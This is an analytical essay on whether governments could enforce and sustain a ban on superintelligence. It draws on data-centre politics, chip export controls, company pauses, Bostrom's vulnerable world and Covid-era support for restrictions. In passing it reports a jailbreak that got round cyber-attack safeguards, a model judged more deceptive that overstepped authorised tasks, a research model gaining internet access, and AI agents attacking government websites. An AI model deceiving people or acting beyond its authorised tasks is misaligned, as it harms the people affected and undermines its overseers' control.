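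Presidential opposition can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's government also rejected a ban. It did so even though the country's largest AI companies are mostly branches of American ones. In September it still preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", according to its reply in Goldsmith and Wood's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written exchange in the House of Lords. Low salience and the hope of economic growth are common to both countries.

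### Data centres and the midterms

Opposition to data centres has had more direct results. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. The local ballot contests of November 2026 also went against data centres. Residents who lose sleep because of noise or pay more for electricity have a reason to attend a council meeting, and the council can usually refuse permission.

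Campaigners have tried to turn this into a control on AI itself. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate sent the bill to a committee. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) described it as a marker for the populist left, while Axios noted that the issue has put Sanders on the same side as Steve Bannon. New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in June, but the governor had not signed it a month later.

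A ban on new data centres would be easy to enforce, because nobody can build one in secret next to a town. It would slow frontier development if the whole country adopted it. But existing chips would keep running, and algorithmic progress would let companies do more with them. Votes against noisy buildings are also weak evidence of whether Americans would stop a training run that nobody can see or hear.

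The Democrats won the midterms, but not because of AI. Their victory gives Casar and his allies more influence over what Congress debates, and investors worried that the result would slow data centre construction. A serious federal ban would still need many Republican votes. In November the Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a special committee of both houses to deal with AI that automates AI research, which suggests that even sympathetic policy experts think Congress is far from legislating.

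### Controls that no mass movement demanded

America has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials designed these controls because they worried about China's military, and most voters have probably never heard of them. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls failed, because Chinese companies narrowed the gap with America and learned to build cheaper models. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, though, and smuggling weakened them. The controls do show that a government can limit the supply of frontier chips for years without much public support. Some members of Congress want to tighten them through the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which has sponsors from both parties and went to committee in April.

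On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used the same kind of power against an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The department was worried that users had found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyber-attacks. According to DW, the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

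The withdrawal lasted about two and a half weeks. Officials first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the models no longer needed an export licence. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security problems. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). An official later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

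The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a frontier company. Anthropic shut off its best products overnight after receiving one letter under existing law, without a prior election, new agency or change in public opinion. But the order did not restrict training, and anyone could see that Anthropic had obeyed it, whereas a secret training project would have been much harder to detect.

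The order also didn't restrain anyone abroad. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, that anyone could download and run without US permission. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order changed at most the timing and advertising of the release. Customers who lost access to an American model still had an alternative, and other governments learned that the US could cut off their access without warning.

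OpenAI has stopped some of its own work without being ordered to. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

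These pauses show that a company can halt frontier training quickly and restart it later without collapsing, which weakens the argument that competition makes any pause impossible. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and none of its rivals had to pause. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An eleven-day pause harms a company far less than a ban with no end date, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would obey such a ban.

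Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the proposed American ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That is slightly unfair to OpenAI, given its pause in August. But the sponsors are right that only the companies decide whether the promised conditions have been met.

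### How two leaders responded to events

Campaigners who concentrate on leaders expect alarming events to change their minds. President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are a small test:

| Date | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 14 September | Called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 22 September | Told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI |
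| 4 October | Announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence |
| Early November | Said "I don't mind guardrails", if they did not leave America far behind China |
| 19 November | Said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

His tone changed within two months, and he agreed with President Xi to work on "joint guardrails". During that time, Americans learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked government websites, technology shares fell and his party lost the midterms. Any of these could have influenced him, as could unreported conversations with advisers. His position on binding rules did not change. He had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and someone who believes that has a reason to accept safety measures only if they don't slow the race.

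Trump's administration had acted far more forcefully in June, though he was no more worried about extinction then. It was responding to a specific danger, that foreign hackers might misuse two named models. That suggests he will accept drastic controls on AI when he sees a threat from an enemy, but persuading him that AI itself is the threat would be a different task.

Burnham moved further in the same period, at least in what he said. In October, his government's answer to more powerful AI was better defences. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, announced stronger cyber-security and a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause a major incident. On 30 November, he told a committee of MPs that he was "drawing a line in the sand". He had just received a letter from the government's AI Security Institute warning that AI might advance faster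 than people's ability to control it, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

He also mentioned private conversations with AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene, and a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyber-attacks. He did not mention voters or the lawmakers who had asked for a ban. Expert advice and the companies' fear seem to have influenced him more directly than public opinion, although ControlAI and others had spent more than a year making the subject familiar in Parliament.

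Burnham proposed four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The principles are that people should be able to control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be used for good. He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, which would provide some of the access needed to enforce a limit on training. But the principles contain no such limit, and a company that satisfied all four could still try to build superintelligence.

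## Would public support last once the costs were felt?

Voters would give up almost nothing under Burnham's four principles, but more under a ban on superintelligence, which might have to last a lifetime. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that holding off superintelligence for eighty years "might well be enough". Eighty years covers 20 American presidential elections. If each had a 5 per cent chance of producing a government that repealed the ban, the ban would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving them all.

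### Koonin's argument from benefits

Besides his doubts about inspection and the self-interest of states, Koonin argues that voters would not keep accepting the losses that restraint brings. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose main use is mass destruction. Most countries that decided against building them gave up nothing their citizens would miss, so governments could keep to that policy for decades. AI, however, already helps researchers find drugs and doctors read scans, and Koonin thinks it may do more for productivity than anything since electrification.

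A country that stopped developing AI would therefore give up better cancer tests, larger harvests and a growing amount of income. Objectors would include oncologists, farmers, programmers and teachers, and eventually anyone who might need an AI-assisted doctor. Koonin concludes that no government could resist so many people indefinitely, whatever treaty it had signed.

He also thinks anger about lost jobs, bias, fake videos and surveillance could not keep a limit popular, because people are angry about how companies and governments use AI, not about America developing it. He adds that if America fell behind, the leading developers would be in countries where voters and courts could not address those complaints.

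Polls contradict part of Koonin's argument, since most Americans already wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned months before he wrote. But he is right about what makes people act. They turn out to vote against a noisy data centre, while hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of superintelligence.

### What would people lose?

The MIRI draft and most other proposals would leave existing systems in use, a possibility Koonin does not consider. Under such a limit, an oncologist would keep her software, and companies could go on improving specialised medical AI. She would lose only the improvements that more powerful general models might have brought. People usually mind losing something they have more than missing a gain of the same size, so a ban of this kind should be easier to sustain.

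People have long accepted that kind of loss from drug regulation. Since 1962, American companies have had to prove that a new medicine works before selling it, which delays good drugs as well as bad ones, but most patients never know which drug they are waiting for. In October 1988, however, AIDS activists, who knew exactly which drugs they wanted, protested at the regulator's headquarters, and it soon gave dying patients faster access. A ban on superintelligence would be in similar danger of being loosened once patients could name a treatment it was keeping from them.

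So far, most people don't seem to value AI very highly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports what people would pay for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for help with physical health or personal finance, and $2 for emotional support. These figures probably understate how much people would mind a strict ban, because someone who relies on a service may demand far more to give it up than they would have paid to get it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay anything, so the people who would lose most from a ban might be those who had never supported one.

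Dependence on AI could weaken support for a ban over time. A firm that has replaced its accounts department with AI can't quickly hire the accountants back, and Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse. Dependence matters less while a ban leaves existing models alone. But if those models became able to do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to restrict inference too, and people would start losing services they relied on.

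There is little evidence yet that growing use of AI has made people less uneasy about it. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause, and in October 2026 a similar share of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the comparison shows only that unease has not fallen sharply.

Job losses could increase support for a ban, but the promise to leave existing systems in use makes this less likely. A clerk who loses her job to a model released in 2026 gains nothing from a ban on a stronger one. She might prefer a tax on AI companies or help with retraining. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, an alternative that included help for displaced workers made voters less keen to ban a local data centre, though it also included safety rules. Misuse of AI may likewise lead voters to demand protection from criminals, which Burnham's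 government first offered, without making them want to stop development.

### Limits on research and privacy

A ban like the MIRI draft would fall hardest on the few thousand researchers whose work it restricted. Much of this work is mathematics they now publish freely. An American appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code, so a law against publishing training methods would probably face a court challenge.

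Ordinary people would notice little at first, because few own anything close to 16 H100 chips. But as training methods improved, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that being sure of stopping a determined person from building a dangerous open model would mean "massive government intrusion into private life". He prefers several safeguards that each work about 95 per cent of the time, and accepts that some people will get past them. This approach would be sensible for most dangers, but not for one in which a single failure could kill everyone.

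Even mild supervision needs considerable power. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) examines a scheme in which companies volunteer for checks by private inspectors. The inspectors would still need government licences, access to secret systems and the authority to demand information. Stout also fears that central control would slow the spread of AI that defends against attacks. A freeze on new models would hold back attackers too, but attackers could keep finding new uses for existing models.

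### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks how much freedom people would have to give up if a technology made mass destruction easy. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

To show what this might involve, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It might then try to confiscate all glass, using police raids and paid informers to find what people had hidden.

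Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

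Bostrom expects only limited protection from giving up particular technologies or changing people's motives. He thinks a general solution would need extremely effective policing and global governance. He describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Because it would take years to build, a government that waited until someone invented a technology that destroys civilization by default might be too late.

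Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He acknowledges that such a system could protect dictators and make people afraid to be different, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Training frontier AI still takes thousands of chips, so it is not yet like the easy bomb. If a home computer were ever enough, AI could be harder to control than the bomb. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is less reassuring about AI than about bombs, because someone could cause a catastrophe by building a superintelligence they sincerely believed was safe.

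*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a better objection, that a state with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily use it to do so. Almost every government wastes money on farm subsidies, for example, because a small, well-organised group benefits. The essay proposes relying on protective technologies such as vaccines instead. Readers replied that it exaggerates what Bostrom recommends, and that surveillance could be temporary and cover only certain activities. The essay's alternative is weaker for AI than for disease, because no comparable protection against superintelligence exists yet.

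In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns that repression may create people who want to destroy civilisation. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but Ćirković also makes a useful practical suggestion, which is that researchers map which lines of work lead to dangerous technologies so that governments can restrict those and leave everyone else alone. An early limit on large training runs would be roughly that kind of targeted restriction. A government that waited until powerful AI could be built on small machines would have to either accept the danger or adopt something much closer to the Panopticon.

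### Power and force

An agency able to stop anyone's computing could abuse that power. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft would protect the two powers from each other but not protect smaller countries from them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that emergency measures taken in humanity's name would serve "a global security elite". The two powers might, for example, keep the strongest existing models for their own armies and spies. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the chance that measures against an existential danger do more harm than good. Independent courts and a wider vote could reduce this risk but would also slow enforcement.

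The greatest risk from a ban is war. As a last resort, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept "limited military action — or even war" against a state that refused to stop. The objection is that a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause one, especially if the state had nuclear weapons. Hobson and Corry add that people have often used the protection of humanity to justify violence.

Whether force could be worth the risk depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 400 million lives. A strike certain to stop it would save lives on average only if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion. If there was only an even chance that the site was training a superintelligence, the limit would fall to 10 per cent. But for someone sure that the project was real and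 would kill everyone, even a certain nuclear war would be the lesser disaster. (These sums leave out future generations, and milder options such as sanctions or sabotage.) A coalition that overestimated the danger could therefore reason logically and still start a terrible war needlessly.

A mistaken attack on a data centre could turn voters against the whole ban. Governments do make such mistakes. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. About seven in ten Americans supported the invasion when it began, but by 2005 only about half thought it had been right.

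### Did people tire of Covid-19 restrictions?

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent test of whether people will keep supporting burdensome rules. For *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* (2023), de Wit, de Ridder and colleagues surveyed 54,010 people in the Netherlands in 12 rounds between April 2020 and May 2021. Average support stayed above 3 on a five-point scale, and they found no gradual decline across all the measures. Support was lowest for limits on visitors at home and on foreign travel, which demanded more of people than washing their hands.

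Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, followed 20,475 people from the same project until March 2022. Support for most measures fell until September 2021, recovered by late November and then fell again. They conclude that support broadly followed the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules. Yet *Cohort profile*, which also describes this project, reports that support for every measure fell over two years and did not seem to follow hospital admissions. The analyses cover different periods, so it remains unclear how much of the change was a response to the danger and how much was fatigue. The participants were volunteers, and 63 per cent of those in the 2025 study had higher education, compared with 34 per cent of the population.

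Evidence from other countries is less encouraging for an AI ban, which would depend on the same public goodwill as pandemic restrictions. De Wit and colleagues cite American surveys in which support for social distancing fell from 89 per cent in April 2020 to 79 per cent in July and 78 per cent in November. They also cite a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced acceptance more than making it stricter. *Key factors affecting people’s unwillingness to be confined during the COVID-19 pandemic* analysed 109,515 answers from Spain between April and September 2020 and found that people grew less willing to stay at home over that period. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* found that people in four Western democracies became less satisfied with their political system as the burden on them grew.

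These results suggest that support for a ban could fade, since the ban might have to last 40 times as long as the pandemic restrictions did. But lockdowns required millions of people to give up seeing their friends, while a limit on frontier training would require almost nothing of most people from day to day. In that respect it is closer to the measures that demanded little of people and kept their support.

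People could also see what the Covid-19 rules were for, because newspapers reported the deaths every day. If a ban on superintelligence succeeded, there would be no deaths to report, and after some quiet years voters might decide the danger had been imaginary. Bostrom thinks people would accept very harsh measures after a few cities were destroyed, but that without such clear evidence the will to act may never appear.

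### Is alarm about AI another Covid panic?

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, warns against rushed regulation and thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, because it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence rather than a single thing to regulate. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* concludes from the pandemic, as many critics do, that governments acting to prevent a catastrophe can excuse their failures and extend their powers.

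The comparison with Covid restrictions is fair in some ways. In 2020 governments had to act before they understood the danger, and some kept schools closed long after it was clear that children were at low risk. An agency set up to prevent extinction could also be slow to admit that a rule had become unnecessary, particularly if its budget depended on the threat.

But "panic" is a poor description of the response to a disease that killed millions of people, even if some of the rules were mistaken. It doesn't describe AI policy so far well either. Governments imposed lockdowns within weeks, whereas California and New York debated their AI laws for months and then dropped the strictest parts. Lind prefers to rely on existing law, but that works best for harms that a court can punish afterwards, and a court could not do that after human extinction.

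ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023) rejects the pandemic comparison for a different reason, arguing that AI, unlike a virus, is a valuable tool people want to use. Koonin makes the same point, and it means a limit on AI would have opponents that virus control never had. The two cases also differ in which mistakes governments can correct. A government that closed schools unnecessarily could reopen them, and one that banned superintelligence unnecessarily could lift the ban, although some patients might have died waiting for better medicines. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a government that wrongly allowed superintelligence could not correct its mistake.
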